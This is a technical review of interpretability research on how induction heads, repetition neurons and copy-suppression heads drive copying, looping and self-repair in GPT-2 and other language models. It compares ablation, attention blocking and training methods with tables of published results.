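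Several of the methods aim to reduce looping, a problem related to copying in which a model generates the same phrase over and over. Once the model has written a phrase twice, its output contains repeated text, and an induction head will predict a third copy. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as an uncontrolled form of learning from the prompt, but reports that a second mechanism also sustains loops. A method can therefore reduce looping without weakening copying much.

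### Blocking only the induction pattern

An experimenter can leave a head in place and block only the attention weights that form its induction stripe. Setting an attention score to minus infinity before the softmax makes the corresponding weight exactly zero. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, did this to the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest induction scores in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B.

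The models had to label short sequences after seeing labelled examples. In one task, "X H X H" was labelled "Foo" because two letters alternate, and "Z E W F" was labelled "Bar". In another, a fruit followed by an animal was labelled "Foo". For the word pairs, the researchers blocked attention to any token that had followed an earlier token of the same category as the current one. When the current token was a fruit, for example, the model could not attend to an animal that had followed an earlier fruit. For the letters, they blocked attention only to tokens that had followed labels, colons and line breaks.

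The table gives accuracy with ten examples in the prompt and 3% of heads altered. Guessing would score 50%.

| Task and model | Intact | Pattern blocked | Whole heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, Llama-3-8B | 91.3% | 58.7% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Letters, InternLM2-20B | 88.1% | 61.2% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| Word pairs, Llama-3-8B | 99.4% | 82.2% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| Word pairs, InternLM2-20B | 95.6% | 83.3% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

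In Llama, blocking the pattern did more than half as much damage as removing the heads. In InternLM, it did more damage than removing them. Crosbie and Shutova took this as a sign that the heads depend on the pattern.

Another explanation is that the softmax moves blocked attention to other positions. In the three-word toy model, the induction head gives "dogs" 0.974 of its attention. If we block that weight, the softmax splits the attention evenly among the other four positions, which hold "job" and "washing" twice each. Those two words gain 3 logits each, and the probability of "dogs" falls to 0.02. Removing the head would leave each of the three words at 0.33. Blocking can therefore make wrong words more likely than removing the head would. In a real model, much of the freed attention might go to the first token and do less harm.

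Blocking the pattern should spare the head's other jobs, such as parroting, unless they use the same pattern. GPT-2's L5H5 and L6H9, for example, mark a repeated name by attending to the word after its first mention, so blocking the pattern would disrupt that job too. Crosbie and Shutova tested the blocking only on artificial tasks, so its side effects on ordinary text are unknown.

### Scaling down induction heads

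Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, blame looping on induction heads that dominate the model's output. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* summarises the theory: these heads contribute so much to the logits that they outweigh the other heads, and the model's probability concentrates on the next token of the loop. The proposed remedy, induction head descaling, reduces their influence instead of removing it.

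In the simplest version, the experimenter multiplies each induction head's output by a number c between 0 and 1. Zero ablation is the case where c is 0. Copying may weaken abruptly as c decreases. In the earlier example, where ten heads together give the right token a logit of 30, the probability of that token stays above one half until c drops below about 0.36. A mild reduction could therefore leave the copying of a long passage intact while changing predictions where the heads give a token a smaller logit advantage.

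An author withdrew the newer version of this paper in December 2025, so its theory of looping is best treated as a hypothesis.

### Switching off repetition neurons

MLP neurons are a finer target than heads because a model has hundreds of times as many of them. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons that become more active when a model starts to loop. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each model and scored every neuron:

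Δ(n) = (mean activation in the 30 tokens after the loop begins) − (mean activation in the 30 tokens before)

The researchers tested Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B, LLaMA-3.2-3B and a Japanese model. They counted a text as looping if the same ten tokens appeared three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens, and took the second appearance as the start of the loop. The neurons with the highest scores were mostly in the last layer, with a smaller cluster in the middle layers.

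Setting these neurons to zero from the start of the loop reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. This worked better than switching off random neurons and hardly changed perplexity. Most of the loops continued, so other parts of the model must also sustain them.

Perplexity doesn't measure whether a model can still learn from its prompt. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) tested this mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, using five labelling tasks like those above. They measured recall, the share of patterned sequences that the model labelled correctly. They also had the model translate Czech, German and Chinese into English, and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

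| Switched off | Change in recall, ten examples | Change in BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 250 repetition neurons, middle layers | −0.07 to −0.02 | −0.8 to +0.2 |
| 250 repetition neurons, last fifth of layers | −0.68 to −0.38 | −12.0 to −3.6 |
| Top 3% of induction heads | −0.77 to −0.53 | not reported |
| Late neurons and induction heads together | worse than −0.90 in three of five tasks | not reported |

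The drop in recall on patterned sequences overstates the damage, because removing the induction heads also made the models more likely to call a sequence unpatterned. On the alternating-letters task, removing them lowered recall by 0.77 on patterned sequences but raised it by 0.15 on unpatterned ones. The two kinds were equally common, so overall accuracy fell by about 31 percentage points.

Switching off the late neurons reduced looping by up to 40%. Removing the top 3% of induction heads also reduced it sharply, but some looping returned when more heads were removed. Removing random heads helped a little too. Doan and colleagues recommend targeting the middle-layer neurons, which reduced looping with little harm to the other tasks. The benefit did not extend to the translations, where the share of distinct word pairs fell slightly, by 0.003 to 0.005.

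They also propose that induction heads detect the repetition and then activate the repetition neurons. The joint test only partly supports this, because switching off the neurons made recall clearly worse even after the heads were gone, so the neurons don't depend entirely on the heads. Hiraoka and Inui had also compared which layers contain the most induction heads and repetition neurons. In Gemma-2B, the two cluster partly in the same layers, but induction heads are most common in layer 14 of 18 and repetition neurons in the last layer. Pythia and LLaMA showed no strong match.

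Neither study tested whether a model with these neurons switched off can still complete a repeated passage from its input. In GPT-2 small, removing the 1,000 neurons most strongly coupled to the induction heads reduced the induction gain by only a fifth. Those neurons were chosen by a different rule, but the result suggests that switching off neurons is a weak way to stop copying.

### Training without a reward for copying

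A model learns to copy because copying lowers its loss. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* removed much of this incentive with a training method called Hapax, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. Hapax ignores the loss on any token that induction could have predicted. It skips position j if the two-token sequence at positions j − 1 and j appeared earlier in the input.

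In the dog-washing passage, "dogs" counts on the first reading but not on the second, because "washing dogs" has appeared before. When "she" first appears, "has" follows it, and the next time "had" follows. The pair "she had" is new, so "had" counts, and a model that copied "has" would be penalised. On every token that counts, copying what followed the current token before gives the wrong answer. Hapax therefore trains the model to avoid copying, rather than simply making copying useless.

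The researchers trained models with 1 billion parameters on 41.7 billion tokens, using the same settings as Pythia. Hapax ignored 31.7% of the tokens.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Hapax |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating random tokens, after 5,000 steps | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads whose induction score ever passed 0.8, out of 128 | 12 | 1 |
| Picking out the first of three words | 94.9% | 19.1% |
| Average over 34 tasks that require more than copying | 20.6% | 19.5% |
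| Same tasks, with the right answer absent from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Loss on held-out text, after 5,000 steps | 2.67 | 3.76 |

The choice of tokens matters, not their number. In a control, a model that ignored the same number of random tokens repeated 93.5% of the random sequences correctly and had a loss of 2.70.

The model could still copy at the end of training (19,900 steps). Its accuracy on random sequences was 66% below the ordinary model's, a smaller gap than at step 5,000. Some heads still attended to the right token, but six of the ten with the highest induction scores made that token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model. A stricter version also ignored near-matches, such as "National" with and without a space before it, and so skipped 52.5% of the tokens. This version widened the accuracy gap to 89%, but its average on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9%.

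The 34 tasks include translating single words and naming a country's capital, and the results are good evidence that a model can learn such tasks without copying well. But the average obscures a large drop in accuracy at classifying whole passages. On judging whether a text is positive or negative, accuracy fell from 64.6% to 17.4%. The ordinary model was evidently reusing labels from the examples, since it scored only 2.7% when none of them had the right label, against 36.8% for Hapax. The examples in a prompt usually include the right label, however, so the loss matters in practice.

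The 1.09 increase in loss triples perplexity on ordinary text. Much of this increase comes from the missing copying. On tokens that induction could not predict, the Hapax model had a slightly lower loss than the ordinary model. The Hapax model also got stuck repeating itself less. GPT-4o-mini judged 84% of the ordinary model's continuations as not fluent, and the examples show the ordinary model repeating itself early on.

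### Penalising attention during training

Before settling on Hapax, the same researchers tried to suppress induction heads directly. Penalizing the induction pattern failed because models could copy without it. They also tried resetting the weights of any head whose induction score passed 0.3, but the 160-million-parameter model developed about three times as many induction heads as it would have otherwise. As long as the training text rewards copying, a model tends to learn another way to copy.

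Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, studied what a model does when a penalty stops it from attending to the text it would copy. Their prompts define endings for made-up words, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. One prompt gives the example "big one zud = zud-or-um", and the model must then produce the word for "big many wug". The right answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the closest example writes "wug-or-um".

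They trained SmolLM2-360M on another 1 billion tokens, penalizing attention to the "-um" in that example in the ten heads that contributed most to the copied answer. In two runs, these heads' attention to the ending fell from 0.31 and 0.34 to below 0.01. The model still never wrote the right answer. Of the combined probability it gave to the copied and right answers, 56% went to the copied one in one run and 57% in the other.

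Measurements in the paper suggest that other heads kept part of the copy route open, although the paper describes that route as closed. After the penalty, blocking attention to the "-um" ending still changed the model's preference more than blocking attention to the word "many". Ten heads were probably too few, just as five were too few in GPT-2 medium.

The model also had no other way to work out the answer, and weakening copying doesn't teach a model one. When the researchers replaced 3% of the training text with documents that define endings and then use them, the model wrote 65% to 84% of the answers correctly.

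### Which methods have researchers tried on GPT-2?

*Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) switched features linked to repetition on and off in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-2 small was the most sensitive, reaching the highest repetition score of the three when the features were activated. Its layer 9 features had more effect than its layer 11 features. Switching features off reduced looping nearly as much as the best method compared, but mainly where the text was already repetitive. These results show that the features can cause looping in GPT-2, but they don't show that GPT-2 needs them to copy.

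Removing whole induction heads can even make the text GPT-2 generates more repetitive. One experiment measured how often tokens repeat within short stretches of generated text. Removing the top six induction heads from GPT-2 small raised this measure by 0.31, while removing other heads lowered it by 0.02. The effect peaked at about four heads and was smaller in GPT-2 medium. Removing induction heads also changed the model's top prediction after "The capital of India is" from "home" to "India".

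This result may differ from the Llama results because Doan and colleagues intervened after a loop had begun, when induction was already driving it. An ordinary prompt has no loop to break, and a damaged GPT-2 may default to simpler patterns, such as repeating a prominent word. Copying can therefore decrease while repetition increases. In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) found that removing induction heads from GPT-2 models of several sizes eliminated the models' tendency to recall text in order.

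The next table compares the methods with published results on both their effect and their cost.

| Method | What it changes | Main cost | Tested on exact copying | Tried on GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking the pattern | Some attention weights in a few heads | Up to 40 points on tasks with examples | No | No |
| Middle-layer repetition neurons | 250 neurons | Less than 1 BLEU point | No | No |
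| Hapax | The whole model | Three times the perplexity | Yes | No |
| Attention penalty | Ten heads directly, but all weights can adapt | No right answers gained | No | No |

Hapax requires training a new model, which would have different heads, so it can't be applied to the existing GPT-2. Blocking the pattern needs no training, and GPT-2's main induction heads are already known. An experimenter could block the weights on the token to copy in L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H2 and L7H10, then measure both the induction gain and the loss on ordinary text, as Wang did after removing the same five heads. Blocking would be more selective than removing the heads if it removed as much of the gain and added less to the loss.

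## What happens in later layers when the pattern is suppressed?

When Vaidya and colleagues added a recency bias to layer 5 alone, the induction pattern weakened in every later layer too. GPT-2's predictions may worsen less than these attention patterns suggest, because later heads can offset part of the damage. Heads L10H7 and L11H10 normally suppress copying, and they suppress it less when earlier heads copy less. Other heads contribute more when earlier heads fail. Most of the evidence for this self-repair in GPT-2 comes from sentences with two names, and the evidence from repeated text is weak.

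### Attention after layer 5

The bias changed only the attention scores in layer 5. But the share of attention on the token that induction would copy also fell in layers 6 to 11, while the model attended more to the current token and other recent ones. Vaidya and colleagues measured this on passages they had not used to fit the bias. They plotted each change as the logarithm of a ratio, so a fall from 4% to 2% looks the same as a fall from 20% to 10%.

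The basic two-head circuit doesn't predict this result. The strongest induction heads after layer 5 are L6H9, L7H2 and L7H10. To find "dogs", they need the current token and the previous-token record. Both are in the residual stream before layer 5, so the bias leaves them intact. Since the pattern weakened anyway, something else that layer 5 adds to the stream must affect where later heads attend.

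Later heads may use what L5H1 and L5H5 write. At the second "washing", these two heads add information about "dogs" to the stream. A later head could use this information in its query to match the earlier "dogs", in addition to the usual match with the previous-token record. With the bias, L5H1 and L5H5 write less about "dogs", so the later head's score for the earlier "dogs" would fall.

Alternatively, the bias may shift the residual stream in ways that have little to do with copying. It acts on all 12 heads of layer 5 and at every position, including the first "dogs", where later heads compute their keys. Heads that normally attend to the first token now add information about the current token. Later heads then receive inputs unlike those in training, and their attention could become less precise for that reason alone.

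Path patching could tell these explanations apart:

1. Run the repeated passage through the normal model and save the output of every head in layer 5.
2. Run it with the bias, but give L5H1 and L5H5 their saved outputs. If the induction pattern returns in later layers, those layers depend on what the two heads write.
3. Run it with the bias again, but restore the other ten heads instead. If the pattern returns this time, the wider shift in the stream is responsible.

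Restoring the outputs only at the second "washing" would test the effect on later queries, and restoring them only at the first "dogs" would test the effect on later keys. Vaidya and colleagues did not run this kind of test.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used a related method on heads that retrieve a name from earlier in a sentence. They removed these heads' output from the input of selected later heads, while every other component still received it. Removing the retrieval heads completely made some later heads contribute more, but cutting only the direct connection left those heads' contributions almost unchanged or slightly lower. A later head can therefore respond to changes that reach it through other components, so both explanations remain plausible for the biased GPT-2.

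### How L10H7 and L11H10 suppress copying

GPT-2 small has at least two late heads whose attention clearly depends on what earlier heads have written. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that the main job of L10H7 is to lower the logit of a token that earlier layers are about to copy. They describe three steps, using the phrase "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, in this case a second "love".
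2. At "and", L10H7's query contains this prediction. It matches the key at the first "love", so the head attends there.
3. L10H7's output lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

In a repeated passage, L10H7 attends to the same position as the induction heads, but it finds that position by matching the predicted token rather than the prefix. At the second "washing", the induction heads raise the logit of "dogs", and L10H7 then attends to the first "dogs" and lowers that logit. The copy still succeeds because the suppression is weaker than the copying. If a bias in layer 5 makes "dogs" less prominent in the residual stream, L10H7 should attend to it less and subtract less from its logit.

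Of all the heads in GPT-2 small, L10H7 most strongly suppressed the token that induction would predict in repeated random sequences. It also ranked first for suppressing the copied name in sentences about two people.

The head's weights support the same account. McDougall and colleagues calculated how attending to each token in the vocabulary would change the logits. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. The exceptions were largely function words such as "of" and "the". They then gave the head a query that contained a prediction of one token and compared its scores for every possible key. The predicted token scored highest 95.7% of the time.

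GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to turn the residual stream into logits, so a head that matched identical tokens might also have passed this test. But the match was much weaker when the query represented a token the model had just read than when it represented one the model was predicting.

To see how much of L10H7's behaviour this explains, the researchers built a reduced version of the head. It could only lower the logits of earlier tokens that the model was already predicting strongly, and an average replaced everything else. They compared its effect on the model's predictions with the effect of removing the head:

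share explained = 1 − (average divergence with the reduced head) / (average divergence with the head removed)

On text similar to GPT-2's training data, the reduced head accounted for 76.9% of L10H7's effect as measured by divergence, which is how far the probabilities move from those of the intact model. The share was 82% for the average change in loss, but only 45% when increases and decreases in loss could not cancel out.

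How L10H7 finds the token is less clear than what it does there. When the researchers calculated its attention using only the part of the stream that directly predicts each earlier token, they recovered 25% of the effect. Other information in the stream evidently helps direct the head's attention.

L11H10 also suppresses copied tokens. Once L10H7 has lowered a token's logit, L11H10 has less to suppress. If an experimenter removes L10H7, L11H10 often makes up for some of the lost suppression. Up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on the loss passes through L11H10.

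Suppression is useful on ordinary text because copying is often wrong there. Removing L10H7's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. But when a passage repeats exactly, the copied word is right, so the two heads lower the logit of the correct answer.

### How much repair comes from weaker suppression?

The best measurements of self-repair come from the name task, which uses sentences about John and Mary. The name movers copy "Mary", and heads L10H7 and L11H10 then partly lower its logit. The answer margin is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

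McDougall and colleagues first confirmed that the name movers determine where the two suppression heads attend. They replaced the signal from the name movers to these heads with the signal from a sentence about other people. L10H7 and L11H10 then attended to the two names almost equally, with average differences of 0.08 and 0.0006. This is direct evidence that one head's output can determine where a later head attends in GPT-2, although it doesn't show that this happened in the biased model.

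The researchers next removed the name movers and compared each later head's contribution to the margin before (x) and after (y). A head's share of the self-repair is:

share(c) = (y(c) − x(c)) / Σ (y(i) − x(i)), summing over every later component i

L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39%. They still lowered the logit for "Mary", but by less, because there was less copying to suppress.

Most of the other repair came from backup heads, which respond in the opposite way:

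| | L10H7 and L11H10 | Backup heads |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to a name while the name movers copy it | More | Less |
| Attention to that name after removal of the name movers | Less | More |
| Effect of attending to it | Lowers its logit | Raises its logit |

Both changes help "Mary", even though one group of heads attends to the name less and the other attends to it more.

### Backup heads in the name task

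Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how well the backup heads protect the answer. They removed three name movers from GPT-2 small by setting their outputs to zero. The answer margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. (The intact margin is lower than the 3.55 that Wang and colleagues found, probably because the sentences differ.)

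Removing the backup heads as well revealed how much they had been doing.

| Heads removed together | Fall in margin | Sum of the falls when removed one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| All eleven | 1.30 | 0.67 |

Either group can largely cover for the other, so tests that remove one head or one group make both look unimportant.

The backup heads' increased contribution helps to maintain the answer. The researchers tested this by removing the name movers and freezing the eight backup heads at their outputs from the intact model. The margin fell by 0.57 more than it did when the backup heads could respond. This is only about half of the 1.11 rise in their direct contribution, perhaps because other components adjusted when the backup heads could not.

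Gong and colleagues also developed a way to find backup heads without knowing them in advance. Conditional co-ablation removes each head twice, once from the intact model and once after a chosen set S has already gone, and looks for heads that matter more the second time:

growth(u) = effect of removing u after S − effect of removing u from the intact model

A head's effect is the size of the change in all the logits, with more weight on tokens to which the model assigns higher probability. If we pick one of the eight backup heads and one other head at random, this score ranks the backup head higher 94% of the time, compared with 60% when we rank heads by their effect on the intact model alone.

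The method depends on removing the name movers in particular. The researchers searched for other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, and kept the 16 closest matches. When they removed these sets instead, the score ranked the known backup heads no better than chance, so the backup heads don't respond to just any disruption of the model.

### Repair after removing induction heads

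The evidence that GPT-2 repairs copying in this way is much weaker. Gong and colleagues applied conditional co-ablation to GPT-2 small on repeated random tokens, this time removing a set of induction heads. For every remaining head, they also measured repair directly:

repair(u) = score after removing the induction heads − score after also freezing head u at its intact output

The score is the log-probability of the correct tokens in the second copy. A positive value means the head's response helped the model copy.

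Heads whose importance grew after the removal also tended to contribute more to the repair, but the rank correlation was only 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement. The same comparison using the name movers gave 0.20. The result suggests that some heads respond usefully when induction heads are missing, but it doesn't show how much copying they restore.

The choice of heads also complicates the result. The removed set appears to be the four induction heads that Wang and colleagues listed in 2022 (L5H5, L5H8, L5H9 and L6H9). If so, the strong induction heads L5H1, L7H2 and L7H10 stayed in place and could have continued much of the copying without changing their behavior. A better test would be to remove the five strongest heads and then freeze each of the others in turn.

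Gong and colleagues ran a related experiment on eight models outside the GPT-2 family. They removed each model's top four induction heads together with ten more selected by conditional co-ablation. In every model, this damaged copying more than removing the top four with ten random heads. But in three of the eight, removing the top four with the ten heads that had the next-highest induction scores did at least as much damage. Some of the extra heads may therefore have been copying all along, instead of starting only when the top four were removed.

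Removing GPT-2 small's five strongest induction heads reduces its induction gain by 61%. This loss is measured after any repair by later layers, so the heads could contribute more than that in the intact model.

### Repair in GPT-2 XL and the role of layer normalisation

Gupta and colleagues divided the repair in GPT-2 XL into its sources. They worked on the name task and zeroed the heads that retrieve the right name, starting with the ones that contributed most. Their accounting uses this identity:

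harm = deficit − release − backup − normalisation

The deficit is what the removed heads used to add to the answer margin, and the harm is how much the margin falls without them. Release is the change in the suppression heads' contribution, and backup is the net change in the contributions of all the other heads and MLPs. With ten heads removed, the harm was 0.97 logits smaller than the deficit.

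| Source of repair | Logits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Backup from other heads and MLPs | 0.51 | 53% |
| Release of suppression | 0.32 | 33% |
| Final layer normalisation | 0.14 | 14% |

Release is limited because suppression heads can at most stop suppressing. In the intact model, they subtracted 0.41 logits from the margin, about 9% of it. Removing ten heads released more than three-quarters of that amount. With twenty or more heads removed, backup was at least twice as large as release.

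Layer normalisation can partly compensate for removed heads because GPT-2 rescales the residual stream before converting it into logits. Suppose the final stream has a size of 100, and removing some heads reduces this to 95. Normalisation then divides by the smaller number, which makes the remaining contributions about 5% larger. If the other components were adding 4 logits to the margin, they would now add about 4.2, even though their outputs had not changed.

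This effect is small in GPT-2. In the XL model it never exceeded 0.21 logits, and with more than about 140 heads removed it slightly increased the harm. Gong and colleagues tested its role in GPT-2 small by fixing the rescaling at its normal values. The backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance and stood out even more clearly from the other heads.

The share of the damage that is repaired can also vary with model size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after removals that each caused a deficit of 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model made up slightly more than the whole deficit, while the 12-billion-parameter model made up only about a quarter. The larger model had only 0.2 logits of suppression to release, compared with 1.1 in the smaller one.

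If the same were true of copying in the GPT-2 family, stronger self-repair probably wouldn't explain why GPT-2 medium and large lose so little when their top five induction heads are removed. A better explanation would be that these models have more induction heads. But the comparison comes from another model family and another task, so it is only weak evidence.

### Is the repair already there in the intact model?

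*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that much of the apparent "self-repair", in which a model seems to react to damage, is the normal behaviour of components that already oppose one another.

Suppose that copying heads add 10 logits to "dogs" and that suppression heads always subtract a fifth of what the copying heads add, for a net result of 8 logits. If an experimenter halves the copying to 5 logits, suppression falls from 2 to 1 and the net result is 4. The output has lost only 4 logits while the copying heads have lost 5, so the experimenter might report 1 logit of repair, even though no new mechanism switched on and the suppression heads followed the same rule throughout.

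Ahmad and colleagues tested this idea by changing a signal in steps instead of deleting it. In GPT-2 small, they took pairs of sentences that differed only in which person had which name, and adjusted the outputs of two name movers, L9H6 and L9H9. They write the strength of the signal as λ. At λ = 1 the name movers behave normally, at λ = 0 they no longer favour either name, and at λ = −1 they favour the wrong one. If a later head r responds in fixed proportion to the signal, its contribution to the right answer should follow a straight line:

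E(r, λ) = own(r) + γ(r) × λ

Here own(r) is what the head contributes when the signal favours neither name. A negative slope γ means that the head's contribution rises as the signal weakens.

Ten heads from the published name circuit are in layers 10 and 11, where the change can reach them. Seven of them responded linearly, all with negative slopes. L10H7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.886, followed by L11H2 at −0.127. L10H7 accounts for about 70% of the seven heads' total slope, so most of the opposition in this test came from the head that McDougall and colleagues had already identified as a suppressor.

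At first, L11H10's response was curved rather than linear. L11H10 receives much of the name movers' signal through L10H7, which was responding at the same time. When the researchers controlled L10H7 together with the two name movers, L11H10's response was linear too.

Proportional opposition could also explain Gong and colleagues' table of removals. Suppose the name movers add 1.00 to the margin, and the backup heads add 1.02 minus 0.72 times whatever the name movers add. The total is 1.30. Removing the name movers lowers the margin by 0.28, removing the backup heads lowers it by 0.30, and removing both lowers it by 1.30, exactly as measured. This example shows that heads can compensate for one another without any of them switching on in response to damage. It doesn't confirm the theory, because three adjustable numbers can always fit three results.

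The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first appears. Freezing the backup heads showed that their response protects the answer. Ahmad and colleagues add that the response of most heads they tested fits well with a fixed rule that also operates in the intact model. A head with a negative slope can still support the right answer in normal use. For example, a head with an own value of 0.2 and a slope of −0.1 contributes 0.1 normally and 0.2 once the signal has gone.

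The two studies conflict over L10H6. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a backup head because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 after they zeroed the name movers, which deletes everything those heads write. Ahmad and colleagues instead changed λ, which alters only what distinguishes one name from the other, and found a slope of only −0.012, too small to distinguish from zero. L10H6 might respond to whether any name has been copied, which the stepwise test would not detect. The studies also measured contributions differently, so the conflict may come from their methods rather than the head's behavior.

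Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how general the rule is from ten heads on one task. Their intermediate steps also fell between points they had already used to draw the lines, so they can't rule out a gentle curve. In four larger models classifying statements as true or false, 68 of the 81 components they examined had slopes clearly different from zero. Sixteen of those had positive slopes, meaning they passed the damage on instead of offsetting it. Neither the ten-head experiment nor the one on larger models covered induction.

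For copying, the equivalent test would change the output of L5H1 and L5H5 in steps, from its normal value at the second "washing" to its value in a passage where another word follows. If the output of later heads changed linearly in response, that would favour the explanation that they normally counteract the copying. If it stayed flat and then rose sharply, they would look more like a backup system.

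Opposition between whole layers is an unlikely explanation for GPT-2. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of the seven model families they studied, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions. Their measure averages everything a layer writes, so it could miss opposition from individual heads such as L10H7.

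### Why attention can fall while the output recovers

The census by Vaidya and colleagues measured where heads attend, while the repair experiments measured logits. Attention and logits can move in opposite directions, because the effect of attending to "dogs" depends on what the head writes to the residual stream.

The census also counts attention from heads that suppress the token. Suppose L10H7 puts 0.30 of its attention on the first "dogs" and lowers the word's logit by 3. With the bias in layer 5, its attention falls to 0.10 and it lowers the logit by only 1. The average induction share for layer 10 drops by 0.017 (0.20 divided by 12 heads), but the logit of "dogs" is 2 higher than it would be if L10H7 still suppressed it as strongly. This looks like weaker copying on the attention plot, although the change makes a correct copy more likely.

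Part of the weakening in layers 10 and 11 may therefore reflect less suppression. That can't explain the weakening in layers 6 and 7, which come before both suppression heads and contain three of the five strongest induction heads. The weaker pattern in those layers probably means less copying. Any repair in the biased model was incomplete, because GPT-2 still made more mistakes on the repeated passages.

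Researchers could measure the repair by leaving the bias in layer 5 and freezing L10H7 and L11H10 at their outputs from the normal model. If the logit of "dogs" fell further, the extra drop would show how much of the damage these two heads had been offsetting by suppressing "dogs" less. Freezing the other heads in layers 6 to 11 in the same way would show which of them were restoring the copying and which were weakening it further.
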